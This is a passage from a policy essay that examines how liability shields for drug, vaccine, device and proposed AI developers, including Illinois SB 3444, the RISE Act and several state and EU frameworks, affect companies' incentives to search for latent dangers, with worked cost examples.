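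The Supreme Court narrowed those grounds further in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Hannah Bruesewitz had seizures as a baby after a dose of DTP in 1992. After the program rejected her claim, her parents argued in court that Wyeth should have sold a safer design. The Court ruled 6 to 2 that the act blocks every design-defect claim against a vaccine maker. Justice Sotomayor objected in dissent that nobody would then make sure manufacturers kept their designs up to date with science. Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, relied on federal agencies to do that.

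After the program began, the pre-tax price of DTP fell 34%, from $11.78 in 1988 to $7.73 in 1995, while the price of DT rose slightly. To check safety, Philipson and colleagues compared reported reactions to 13 childhood vaccines from 1990 to 2006. The five that predated the program averaged 15.4 reports per 100,000 doses and the eight newer ones averaged 9.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

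These numbers show little about safety and even less about search. The reporting system began in 1990, so it has no data from before the shield for comparison. Anyone can file a report, whether or not the vaccine caused the illness, and the researchers had to estimate doses from the number of children of the right age. They calculated 8.4 reports per 100,000 doses for DTaP and 4.4 for DTP, the vaccine it replaced, although they describe DTaP as safer. The DTP estimate appears to count children in years when hardly any American children still received it. Manufacturers also filed 42% of the reports, so a company that looked less carefully for reactions might have appeared to sell a safer vaccine.

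Rotavirus vaccines better illustrate how companies can come to search for dangers under a shield. RotaShield went on sale in 1998 to protect babies against severe diarrhea. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of a dangerous bowel blockage, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later studies put the risk at roughly one in 10,000. The trials before approval had included about 10,000 vaccinated babies, so only about one extra case was likely to appear in them. The makers of the next two vaccines then ran trials of more than 60,000 babies each to look for this particular danger. The federal shield covered both vaccines, so the makers probably ran such large trials mainly because regulators and doctors would not have accepted smaller ones.

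### How close the studies come to measuring search

| Study | Change in liability | Main things measured | Closest measure of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helland and colleagues | State caps on punitive damages | Prescriptions | None |
| Gentry and McMichael | *Riegel* | Device approvals, doctors' treatment choices | None |
| Galasso and Luo, on device lawsuits | Waves of lawsuits, and *Riegel* | New devices, lawsuits, reported injuries | Safety-related patents |
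| Galasso and Luo, on implants | More risk for suppliers | Innovation | None |
| Rogers | Loss of a compliance defense | Innovation, new companies, prices, reported injuries | Safety-related patents |
| Philipson and colleagues | Vaccine injury act | Prices, reported reactions | None |

None of these studies counts the trials or safety studies a company ran beyond those the FDA required. Galasso and Luo searched patent titles and summaries for words such as "safe", "reliable" and "failure", which picked out 6.6% of about 114,000 device patents. Companies were more likely to file such patents during lawsuits and returned to their usual rate afterwards. Rogers found more safety-related patents after companies lost their compliance defense. Both results suggest that liability encourages safety research. But patents don't directly measure the search for new dangers, because a company can patent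 a better guard against a known danger or discover a new one without inventing anything.

Injury reports are even harder to interpret, because searching more thoroughly for injuries produces more reports. If a shield led a company to search less, its reported injuries might fall.

The most direct evidence on search is that drug companies seldom run more clinical trials than the FDA requires, which Philipson and colleagues note, citing a 1993 study by Steven Garber. Patients could sue over inadequate warnings at that time, so the threat of lawsuits was evidently not producing many extra trials. Supporters of shields can conclude that they remove little search. Critics can answer that the FDA's requirements were already demanding, and that liability might matter much more in an industry without such requirements. Liability may also encourage cheaper kinds of search that a count of trials would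 miss, such as reanalyzing old data.

### Vioxx

Merck had little legal protection when it dealt with a suspected danger of its painkiller Vioxx. Outside Michigan, courts generally let patients sue a drug maker over inadequate warnings even if the FDA had approved the label. Merck therefore had to expect lawsuits if it missed a serious side effect.

Merck suspected a problem with Vioxx before the drug went on sale. Vioxx was meant to cause less stomach bleeding than older painkillers. In early 1997, Merck scientists planning a trial discussed by email whether patients on Vioxx would have more blood clots than patients on an older painkiller, since the older drugs make clotting less likely. One suggested excluding people at high risk of heart disease so that a difference might not show up.

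The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. In March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Twenty people on Vioxx had suffered heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck's head of research, Edward Scolnick, wrote in an email that the cardiovascular events "are clearly there". In public, the company argued that the difference arose because naproxen protects the heart. The trial could not settle the question because it had no placebo group. The FDA received the results too, but the label did not include a warning about them until April 2002.

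A trial designed to measure Vioxx's heart risk could have settled the question. Merck discussed such trials and planned one in 2002, but canceled it. After Vioxx left the market, Pfizer paid for a similar trial of its rival drug, Celebrex, that enrolled about 24,000 patients and was expected to cost more than $100 million. Vioxx was bringing in about $2.5 billion a year, so a $100 million trial would have cost Merck about two weeks of the drug's sales. Existing data might have been enough, without paying for a new trial. In 2004, researchers at the University of Bern pooled the existing trials and concluded that the danger had been clear by the end of 2000.

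Proof that Vioxx was harmful finally came from a trial Merck ran for a commercial purpose, to test whether the drug could prevent colon polyps. Merck gave 2,586 people either Vioxx or a placebo. Serious clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, occurred in 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on September 30, 2004. An FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

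Most of the lawsuits came after the withdrawal, and they made public much of what Merck had known, including the internal emails and an April 2001 analysis of two trials in people with Alzheimer's disease or early memory loss. In that analysis, 34 people on Vioxx had died, compared with 12 on the placebo. Two researchers who had worked as experts for people suing Merck published these figures in 2008 and reported that the company had not given the FDA the analysis promptly.

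In August 2005 a Texas jury ordered Merck to pay a widow more than $250 million, but Helland and colleagues note that the state's cap on punitive damages limited what she could collect to about $26 million. An appeals court later overturned the award. Merck won most of the cases that went to trial, since heart attacks are common and it is hard to prove what caused a particular one. In November 2007 the company agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the remaining cases.

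The threat of these lawsuits did not lead Merck to run the trial that could have settled whether Vioxx was dangerous, and the sums involved may help explain why. From the start of 2001 until the withdrawal, Vioxx sales came to about $9 billion, nearly twice the settlement. Not all of that was profit, and Merck also paid large legal bills and fines, but each extra pill cost very little to make. A company that expected most victims to be unable to prove their cases could have judged in 2000 that it had more to lose than to gain from a clear answer. A trial that confirmed the danger would also have brought what Wagner calls the "penalty for knowledge".

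Nobody can know whether Merck reasoned like this. Its scientists may have believed that naproxen explained the result, and the company did run other long trials that could reveal heart problems. But the case counts against the idea that exposure to lawsuits is enough to make a company investigate a danger it suspects. If a national version of Michigan's defense had prevented the lawsuits, Merck would also have had much less reason to hand over its emails and unpublished analyses, and doctors would have learned less about how the company had handled the warning signs.

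### The institutions behind the shields

Philipson and colleagues give a theoretical reason why a shield might do no harm in medicine. Liability makes products safer only if it leads companies to do more than the regulator already requires. If the FDA's minimum is at least as strict as the precautions companies would take for fear of lawsuits, liability acts as a tax that raises prices and keeps some patients from treatment. They limit the argument to activities that both an agency and the courts police. An AI developer that can release a model after running only the tests it has chosen has no such minimum to meet, so the argument does little to support shielding it.

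The minimum testing required for drugs is demanding. A company first tries a new drug on 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, then on 100 or more patients, then usually on more than 1,000, and the FDA can refuse approval or ask for more trials. Bad results are therefore found before sale whether or not the company fears a lawsuit. These trials still miss rare dangers. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, there is about a 37% chance that no one in a trial of 1,000 people will have it.

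Regulators try to catch such dangers later through compulsory reports and further studies. *Riegel* made this more important for devices, because patients can no longer sue over a missing trial. *Ensuring Patient Safety and Benefit in Use of Medical Devices* recommends that devices get faster approval only if their makers complete required follow-up studies on time. A shield that depends on prior approval is only as good as the evidence behind it, and this recommendation suggests that follow-up evidence often arrives too late.

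Companies must report certain deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, even though the reports can lead to lawsuits. Between 1999 and 2019, the agency let makers of about 100 types of device file summary reports that it kept from the public, 5.8 million in all. Galasso and Luo compared these with public reports and found that the public ones made lawsuits more likely, while the hidden ones had no effect. Secrecy therefore protected companies from suits, but it also deprived doctors and patients of the information. The study can't show whether secrecy made companies more candid, because the FDA excluded deaths and many serious injuries from the program.

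A duty to report also needs enforcement. Guidant, a maker of implanted defibrillators, learned in 2002 that one of its models could short-circuit, but it did not tell doctors until 2005, after the device had failed in a 21-year-old patient who died. The company later pleaded guilty to misleading the FDA. Private lawsuits may not provide that enforcement. Bexis describes a 2021 decision in which a federal judge in Massachusetts concluded that state law gives patients no right to sue a device maker for failing to report injuries to the FDA.

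Independent researchers found or confirmed many of the dangers described above. The FDA scientist who estimated the harm from Vioxx used a health insurer's records of 1.4 million members, and the Bern researchers used trials that Merck had published or submitted to the FDA. Neither needed Merck's permission. But the records of how millions of people use a commercial AI model belong to its developer. No outside body holds the equivalent of a hospital's patient files, where a pattern of harm might appear before anyone suspects the product.

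The vaccine fund also paid victims who could no longer easily sue. Between 1989 and 2009 it paid out about $2.4 billion, and successful claimants received an average of nearly $1 million, compared with about $420,000 before the program. The fund would be hard to copy for AI because it relies on a list of known injuries and the time within which each appears, and nobody could write such a list for undiscovered capabilities.

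The tax that pays for the fund also affects the incentive to make a safer vaccine. At first the tax reflected each vaccine's expected injuries, at $4.56 a dose for DTP and $0.06 for DT, so a manufacturer that proved its vaccine safer could hope for a lower tax. Since 1998 the tax has been $0.75 for each disease a dose protects against, regardless of how many injuries the vaccine causes, so a company that finds and removes a danger pays the same tax as before.

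## What AI safe harbor laws and bills ask developers to look for

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, the best-known proposal to shield AI developers, would let them choose their own tests. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026, and OpenAI backed it that April. By contrast, when courts and legislatures shielded makers of drugs and high-risk devices, the FDA had already decided which trials those companies must run.

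### What Illinois SB 3444 would have protected

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms". A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train or cost more than $100 million in computing.

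These definitions protect developers only from the largest claims. If the model in the running example destroyed $500 million of property, its developer could still be liable for the full amount. If it destroyed $2 billion in one of the listed ways, the developer could owe nothing. The bill would therefore do the most to weaken developers' incentive to search for the capabilities that could cause the worst harm. It might not protect the developer from claims over the computer worm from the first section, because a criminal directed the work.

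To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety and security protocol and followed it before release, and published a transparency report when it released the model. The protocol must summarize seven things, including the developer's tests for "reasonably foreseeable" critical harms, the thresholds it uses, and how it decides that a model presents new risks and needs more assessment.

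The bill sets no minimum for any of this. A developer has to state "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, so it could comply by saying it won't use any. It can redact trade secrets and security details, and no official has to approve the protocol. The weakest protocol that qualifies would earn the same protection as the most thorough, as with any framework that companies write for themselves.

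The duty to follow the protocol also seems to end at release. A developer must describe how it will monitor a model in use, but if it then neglected that monitoring, it would apparently still be protected unless a court found the neglect reckless.

### How the bill treats a developer that did not look

The clause that matters most for latent capabilities exempts a developer from the protocol and the report if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

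Suppose a developer evaluates Model A, then trains it further to make Model B. If it tests B and finds that B is much better at helping with biological weapons, it foresees a material difference, so it has to follow a protocol and publish a summary of what it found and did. It probably also has to add safeguards, because releasing B without them would look reckless. If it doesn't test B, it can argue that a little more training seemed unlikely to change much. If a court accepts that, the developer needed no protocol or report for B and still has the shield.

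Whether a court would accept it depends on the word "reasonably". A judge could ask what a careful developer would have expected, given how much computing went into B and what competitors had found in similar models. A company that had trained B for several times as long as A would then have a weak case. But the clause depends on what the developer foresees and doesn't mention what testing would have revealed. Requiring a test of B before excusing the developer from assessing B would also be strange. Even a strict judge would probably look only at what the company knew before any testing, so the clause is close to an actual-knowledge rule, with the added condition that the company's expectations were sensible.

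Sensible expectations about a model's capabilities can be wrong. A developer that judged its next model by its last one could, in good faith, have underestimated how much a large token budget would improve the new model's results in hacking tests, because newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones do.

The clause lets a developer compare a new model only with one it has evaluated, so it can't release a long series of untested models by comparing each with the one before. This safeguard doesn't help if the original evaluation missed a latent ability that both models share, such as the ability to help with a weapon. There is then no material difference between them, and the developer can release the new model without further testing of either.

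If the harm would be large enough to count as critical, searching B is worth minus $2 million to the developer, as under the actual-knowledge rule in the running example. The clause adds a reason not to search, because a finding would also bring back the publication duties.

### Other ways to qualify

A developer that had written a suitable protocol could also satisfy the bill by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements for the most capable general-purpose models. It could instead sign an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, including assessments of cyber and biological risks. The agreement would have to let the government release information about its evaluations of public models.

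Both routes could lead to far more searching than a self-written protocol, since federal testers are independent of the developer and the EU's requirements are demanding. But the developer only has to agree to the tests or requirements, and the bill has no rule for a developer that later breaks the EU's requirements or whose model does badly in federal tests.

Under the third and easiest route, a developer that complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework would count as complying with the Illinois act. A company that already obeyed California's AI law might therefore have gained the Illinois shield without running any extra tests.

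### The argument over the bill

In April, the trade news site PPC Land (2026) collected the main positions. OpenAI spokesperson Jamie Radice said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems while still letting people and businesses use them. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of OpenAI's Global Affairs team, testified that a patchwork of state rules "could create friction without meaningfully improving safety", and that state laws work best when they lead toward a common federal system. This is a reasonable argument for uniform rules, but they don't need a liability shield, and California's law already imposed similar duties without one.

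Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and, according to Fortune (2026), supported a rival bill, SB 3261. That bill would require developers to publish a safety and child protection plan and to report incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also make developers liable if their models caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Experts who spoke to Fortune called the standard in SB 3444 "very low".

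Weil objected that companies need the threat of liability to make them worry about catastrophic risks. He also rejected a comparison with nuclear power, where US law sets up shared insurance pools for accidents. He argued that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters, but nobody has comparable knowledge for AI, so a government that covered the worst AI risks without such rules would in effect be giving up on reducing them. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, since insurers would then have to work out how large the risks are.

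Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, said 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The question evidently described a broader exemption than the bill offered, so the poll is weak evidence of how people would judge a conditional exemption. But Cunningham himself wrote in April that sweeping relief was "highly unlikely" to survive in the final version.

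The Illinois General Assembly's record for the bill, *SB3444* (2026), lists four successive deadlines between March and May but no vote. On May 22 the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee. On July 6 Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315, which is based on duties and outside audits.

### The federal RISE Act

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a narrower federal shield called the RISE Act. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2081* (2025), would protect a developer from liability when its product makes an error while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client. According to the bill's findings, uncertainty about who is liable for AI errors holds back useful adoption, and professionals need clear information about AI tools to choose them wisely. To qualify for immunity, the developer would have to publish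 a model specification and a model card, which describes the product's data, tests and limits. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of "known limitations, failure modes, and appropriate domains of use".

The bill would not protect a developer whose model helped a criminal write a worm or make a weapon, since neither is a professional service to a client. It is relevant here mainly because of how it treats a discovery.

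The model card must describe the developer's tests "as rigorously as or more rigorously than industry peers". Read strictly, this sets a standard only for the description. Even if it is read to cover the tests themselves, a developer only has to match its competitors, so the standard would fall if they all tested less. Justice Pashman made the same complaint about the state of the art in asbestos research.

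If the developer discovers a new and material failure mode, it has 30 days to update its documents. Suppose it learns on March 1 that its medical model miscalculates certain drug doses for children. If it publishes the warning on March 30, it keeps its immunity, even for harm to a child on March 20. If it stays silent, it loses immunity only for harm that the missing update causes after the deadline. If a competitor's model has the same fault but the competitor never tested children's doses, the 30 days never start and the competitor keeps its immunity.

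Knowing about a fault therefore hurts the developer less than it would under SB 3444. The developer can keep its protection by disclosing the fault, without fixing it first, unless continuing to sell the product would be reckless or willful. Professionals benefit from the warning, but the developer still gains nothing in court from finding the fault and may lose sales by disclosing it.

The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. Congress had not enacted the bill by December 1, 2025, when it was meant to take effect, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless the current Congress passes it.

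### Private certifiers in California

California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have moved the choice of tests from the developer to a private certifier. In an early version, the state's attorney general would license expert bodies, called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify the models of developers who volunteered. A developer would have an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage if its model was certified when the harm occurred.

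Each certifier would propose its own way to assess dangers, such as cyberattacks, weapons and models that escape control. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's license if new technology made its methods obsolete, or if a model it had certified caused serious harm. This gives the certifier a reason to look for latent capabilities, because missing a dangerous one could end its business. But the developers who hire certifiers have a reason to prefer weaker tests. If several certifiers compete, a developer can choose the one with the least demanding tests, and the attorney general may not learn that those tests were weak until a certified model hurts someone.

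Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored the bill, favors this model because it believes expert bodies under public oversight can update technical rules as quickly as AI changes, while legislatures can't. It argues that legal protection gives companies a reason to join these bodies. Policy analyst Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes a related plan in which government-authorized private bodies would certify developers, and certified developers would gain protection from tort claims over their customers' misuse of models. Ball worries that judges and juries would otherwise make AI policy case by case, after the harm, in a field few of them know well.

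That worry is fair, but developers have fewer other reasons to search for misuse risks than for other risks. If Ball's certifiers tested thoroughly for misuse, his plan could produce more search than the threat of lawsuits does now. Otherwise, the plan would remove one of the few incentives to search for these risks.

Ball has also drafted a statute that centers on developers' own "safety and security frameworks". At least one section applies only to companies with 25 million or more monthly users in the United States. User numbers are a poor guide to latent danger, because a small laboratory can build a very capable model that few people use.

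SB 813 stalled in the state senate's appropriations committee in 2025.

### Texas and Colorado

MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* reports that some states offer or propose protection to companies that follow the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. This voluntary framework recommends activities such as testing a model with hostile prompts, but it sets no budgets or pass marks, so a company can follow it closely and still search very little.

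Texas went further by putting a developer that finds its own violation in a better legal position than one that waits for the state to find it. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on January 1, 2026, a company is not liable for a violation that it discovers through its own testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from others. The same applies to a violation it finds in an internal review while substantially following NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognized framework.

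The reward barely applies to latent dangerous capabilities, however. The act mostly forbids building or using AI with a bad intention, such as encouraging self-harm or crime. If a model can write computer worms but its developer never intended that, the developer has not violated the act and has no violation to discover. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and the defense protects only against the state's penalties. Victims can still bring ordinary tort suits, which a developer with a dangerous model would fear more.

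Colorado's 2024 AI act offered a similar defense to companies that discovered a violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review and otherwise followed the NIST framework or an equivalent, but it also required them to cure the violation. That extra condition makes sense because finding a problem doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed. But the act dealt with unlawful discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Lawmakers postponed its start to June 2026 and moved to replace it with a narrower law, so the 2024 text is more useful for drafting new laws than for determining what protects a company today.

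### Duties to search that carry no shield

The European Union has the most detailed search requirements, but following them does not protect developers from victims' lawsuits. Experts finished its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company can follow it to show that it meets the binding duties in the EU's AI Act. The Act presumes that a model falls under the strictest of those duties if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in SB 3444.

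The code's safety chapter requires developers to look into four named risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) and to consider whether the model poses others. Their elicitation must match what realistic attackers could achieve. They must also include open-ended testing designed to reveal unexpected behavior and abilities, which is the most important requirement for latent capabilities. They usually need independent outside evaluators as well.

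The code also has an exemption for models that resemble earlier ones, but unlike SB 3444, it requires the developer to test the new model first. A developer can skip some of the work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has been through the full process. The developer must run up-to-date benchmarks and show that the new model scores no higher than the old one, apart from a negligible margin. It must also know of no change in design or capability likely to raise the risk. The developer of Model B would therefore have to run some tests to use the exemption, though quick benchmarks could still miss a capability that appears only after an extensive search.

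California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles SB 3444 without the immunity. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. A catastrophic risk has to be "foreseeable and material", and developers choose their own tests. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, far less than the $20.5 million that a search is worth in the running example, so the fine alone isn't enough to make a company promise an expensive search. But a California developer that meets a low standard it set for itself can still lose a negligence case before a jury, whereas SB 3444 would have protected it from negligence claims over critical harms.

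New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois then became the third state to impose such duties, and the first to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with its obligations, so the audit should catch a company that skipped a test it had promised. But a company that promised very little could still pass, because the auditor has no general duty to search the model for new dangers.

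Congress has considered putting similar duties into federal law. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June. The draft would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to third-party audits. The Secretary of Commerce could set minimum quality standards, which might stop companies from complying with empty plans.

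A Senate draft went further in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, and that they planned to override state AI laws. A power to block releases would come closest to what the FDA does with drugs. A developer that needed permission would have to produce evidence however it rated its chances in court, and the value of that evidence would depend on what the government asked for.

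### Proposals to widen liability

Other proposals would make developers pay for more of the harm their models cause, so missing a danger would cost them more. The Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) is the clearest opposite of a compliance defense. Its findings would establish in law that those who carry on abnormally dangerous activities are liable "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice". An essay in Noema also compares AI to dynamite and wild animals.

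The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices. Under strict liability, victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, but they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

The group's other complaint is that developers use business contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that build on their models. These contracts can reduce a developer's incentive to search. In the running example, suppose they shift half of all damages from a strictly liable developer to its customers. Releasing a model without a search then costs the developer $12.5 million on average. If it searches, it pays $65 million in the 5% of cases where the model is dangerous ($40 million for safeguards and $25 million for remaining harm), or $3.25 million on average. Search is therefore worth $9.25 million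 to the developer, less than half its value to society. The customers bear the other half of the damages, but they are badly placed to do the search themselves because they can't retrain the model or study its internal records.

Trahan released another draft, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, on October 7, 2026. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report, says developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A developer could not escape liability by pointing to a framework or by showing that a careful company would have missed the danger. The draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Third parties are the victims whom commercial motives protect least. Trahan's release,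 carried by Targeted News Service, calls the text a discussion draft, which is an earlier stage than a bill. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Wider liability has support in both parties. At a hearing on September 30, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed making technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, which put him at odds with much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He and the Democrat Chris Murphy later proposed a bill that would make developers liable if they fail to place reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The bill's effect on search would depend on how courts interpret "reasonable". Developers would have a strong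 reason to test if courts expected them to measure these skills, since a developer can't limit a skill it hasn't measured. But if courts considered only the skills a developer knew about, they would favor developers that hadn't tested.

Weil thinks legislation is needed to fill a gap in current law. Stanciuc reports that he warned an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that the law would hold nobody responsible. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes that would make companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

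### The Trump administration's refusal of a shield

The administration has rejected liability exemptions for AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). On CNBC the following week, he said that the companies had warned of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking for a "liability shield", and that this would be "bad business for the American people" (Pringle, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Fortune, 2026). He added that the laboratories could slow down whenever they wanted.

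Bessent, like Weil, wants the people who create a risk to bear its cost. But Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new rules, while Weil thinks existing law is too weak. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that legal experts also have doubts about existing law. Few precedents show how careful developers must be, or how courts would divide the blame between a developer and the business that used its model. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts alone.

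Without a shield, then, developers remain under negligence law, with all its uncertainty about how much testing courts will expect.

On October 9 the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, also warned that companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm or face unspecified consequences. The warning did not require testing, and companies can disclose only what they have noticed. In March, the White House had asked Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without creating a federal duty to test, lawsuits would be the main legal reason left to search for dangerous capabilities.

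### The texts compared

The table leaves out proposals whose terms are still too general to compare.

| Text | Required search | Unknown capabilities | What a finding does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developer's own protocol | Excused if the developer reasonably foresees no change | Can restore publication duties and make release reckless | Returned to Assignments in May; Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
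| RISE Act | Model card comparable to competitors' | Immunity continues until discovery | Starts a 30-day deadline to update documents | Not enacted |
| California SB 813, early version | Set by a private certifier | Depends on the certifier | Depends on the certifier | Stalled in 2025 |
| Texas AI act | None, but testing can earn a defense | Rarely a violation without intent | Protects against state penalties | In force |
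| Colorado AI act, 2024 text | Reasonable care against discrimination | Covered if reasonably foreseeable | Protects if the company also cures the violation | Postponed, with a narrower replacement planned |
| EU code of practice | Strong elicitation and open-ended tests | Developers must look for them | Developer must assess and manage the risk | Finished in 2025; voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Developer's own framework | Covers only foreseeable risks | No shield to lose | In force |
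| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | No shield to lose | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety duties with a yearly outside audit | Audit checks compliance | Duties rather than a shield | Signed in July 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | None directly | Developer liable despite reasonable care | Lets the developer prevent harm it would pay for | Discussion draft |

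## Safe harbor designs that keep search worthwhile

A legislature that wants to protect developers without discouraging search can change what earns the protection, how much it covers, how long it lasts, or who does the searching. This section compares these options using the running example, in which a model that has passed the prescribed tests still has a 2.1% chance of being dangerous, and a further search that would establish whether it is dangerous is worth about $8.5 million to society. That search is worth nothing to a developer with a complete compliance defense, or about minus $0.8 million if a finding would oblige the developer to install safeguards. Except where noted, the figures below assume a developer that can pay its debts and would be strictly liable without protection.

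### Making further search a condition of protection

A statute could limit protection to developers that have run the prescribed tests and done any further search that was worth its cost to society. A developer that skipped such a search would lose its protection and expect to pay $10.3 million, which is 2.1% of $500 million. If it searched, it would expect to spend $0.8 million on safeguards and owe nothing else. The search is therefore worth $9.5 million to the developer, slightly more than the $8.5 million it is worth to society, because the protection also covers harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The condition would apply only to searches that cost less than $8.5 million, so the developer would do those and decline more expensive ones, which is the right result for society.

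This is close to negligence judged by constructive knowledge. The developer gains more than it would under that rule only if it can learn before release that its search was good enough, for instance because an auditor approved the plan. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a related bargain in which companies receive immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. But an audit may only confirm that a company did what it promised, so the statute would have to require the auditor to judge whether the company had searched enough.

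Courts sometimes weigh the cost of a precaution that an industry has neglected. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A search for latent capabilities is much harder to price. If it takes $5 million of staff time and computing and delays a release by a month, the developer will argue that the delay cost millions more. A court that accepts too high a figure will excuse the developer for skipping a search it should have done.

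Doubt about enforcement also weakens the condition. If a search costs $5 million, the developer gains from it only if a court is at least 57% likely to enforce the condition. The condition also fails if the developer would lose little money without the shield. Under an actual-knowledge rule, for instance, the statute would have to make skipping the search itself a ground for liability. A developer with only $100 million would value the search at about $1.2 million.

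### Protecting against part of the damages

A simpler rule would make a compliant developer strictly liable for half of the harm. If it doesn't search further, it expects to pay $5.2 million. If it searches and finds a danger, it pays $40 million for safeguards and $25 million for its half of the remaining harm, which averages $1.3 million after accounting for the chance of finding one. The search is therefore worth about $3.8 million to the developer, which is less than half its value to society but much better than nothing.

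The developer would pay for a $5 million search only if it still bore at least 63% of the damages. If it bore less than about 9%, the search would be worth nothing to the developer, because safeguards would cost it more than they saved it in damages.

Legislatures more often cap damages, which works quite differently for the most dangerous models. The table shows what further search is worth to the developer if safeguards prevent 90% of the harm.

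| Harm from a dangerous model without safeguards | Full strict liability | Liability for half | Liability capped at $250m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | $8.5m | $3.8m | $3.3m |
| $2bn | $36.3m | $17.7m | $0.2m |

For the smaller harm, the two kinds of protection have similar effects. For the larger one, the cap removes nearly all of the incentive, because the developer would owe almost as much with safeguards as without them.

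The best-known American liability cap is in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the nuclear industry owes for an accident to the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers' safety practices, and that a similar cap could persuade companies to volunteer for certification. They also point out that a liability cap does not limit the harm itself. Such a cap may work well as a reward for certification, but the certifier would then have to require the searches that the cap makes unprofitable.

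Halving damages raises the value of further search from $0.2 million to $0.7 million for the developer with only $100 million. This developer loses everything if it misses a danger, whether it owes full or half damages, but half damages leave it with more money if it finds the danger and installs safeguards.

The obvious drawback is that victims recover only half of their losses, however strong their case. A government could pay the rest from a public fund, perhaps financed by a levy on developers. A levy that was the same for every developer would not restore the missing incentive, just as the flat vaccine tax does not reward manufacturers for making a safer product.

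### Immunity for dangers that a developer reports

A legislature could instead exempt developers from liability for dangers they find, report and fix. How much this rewards searching depends on what happens to developers that don't search.

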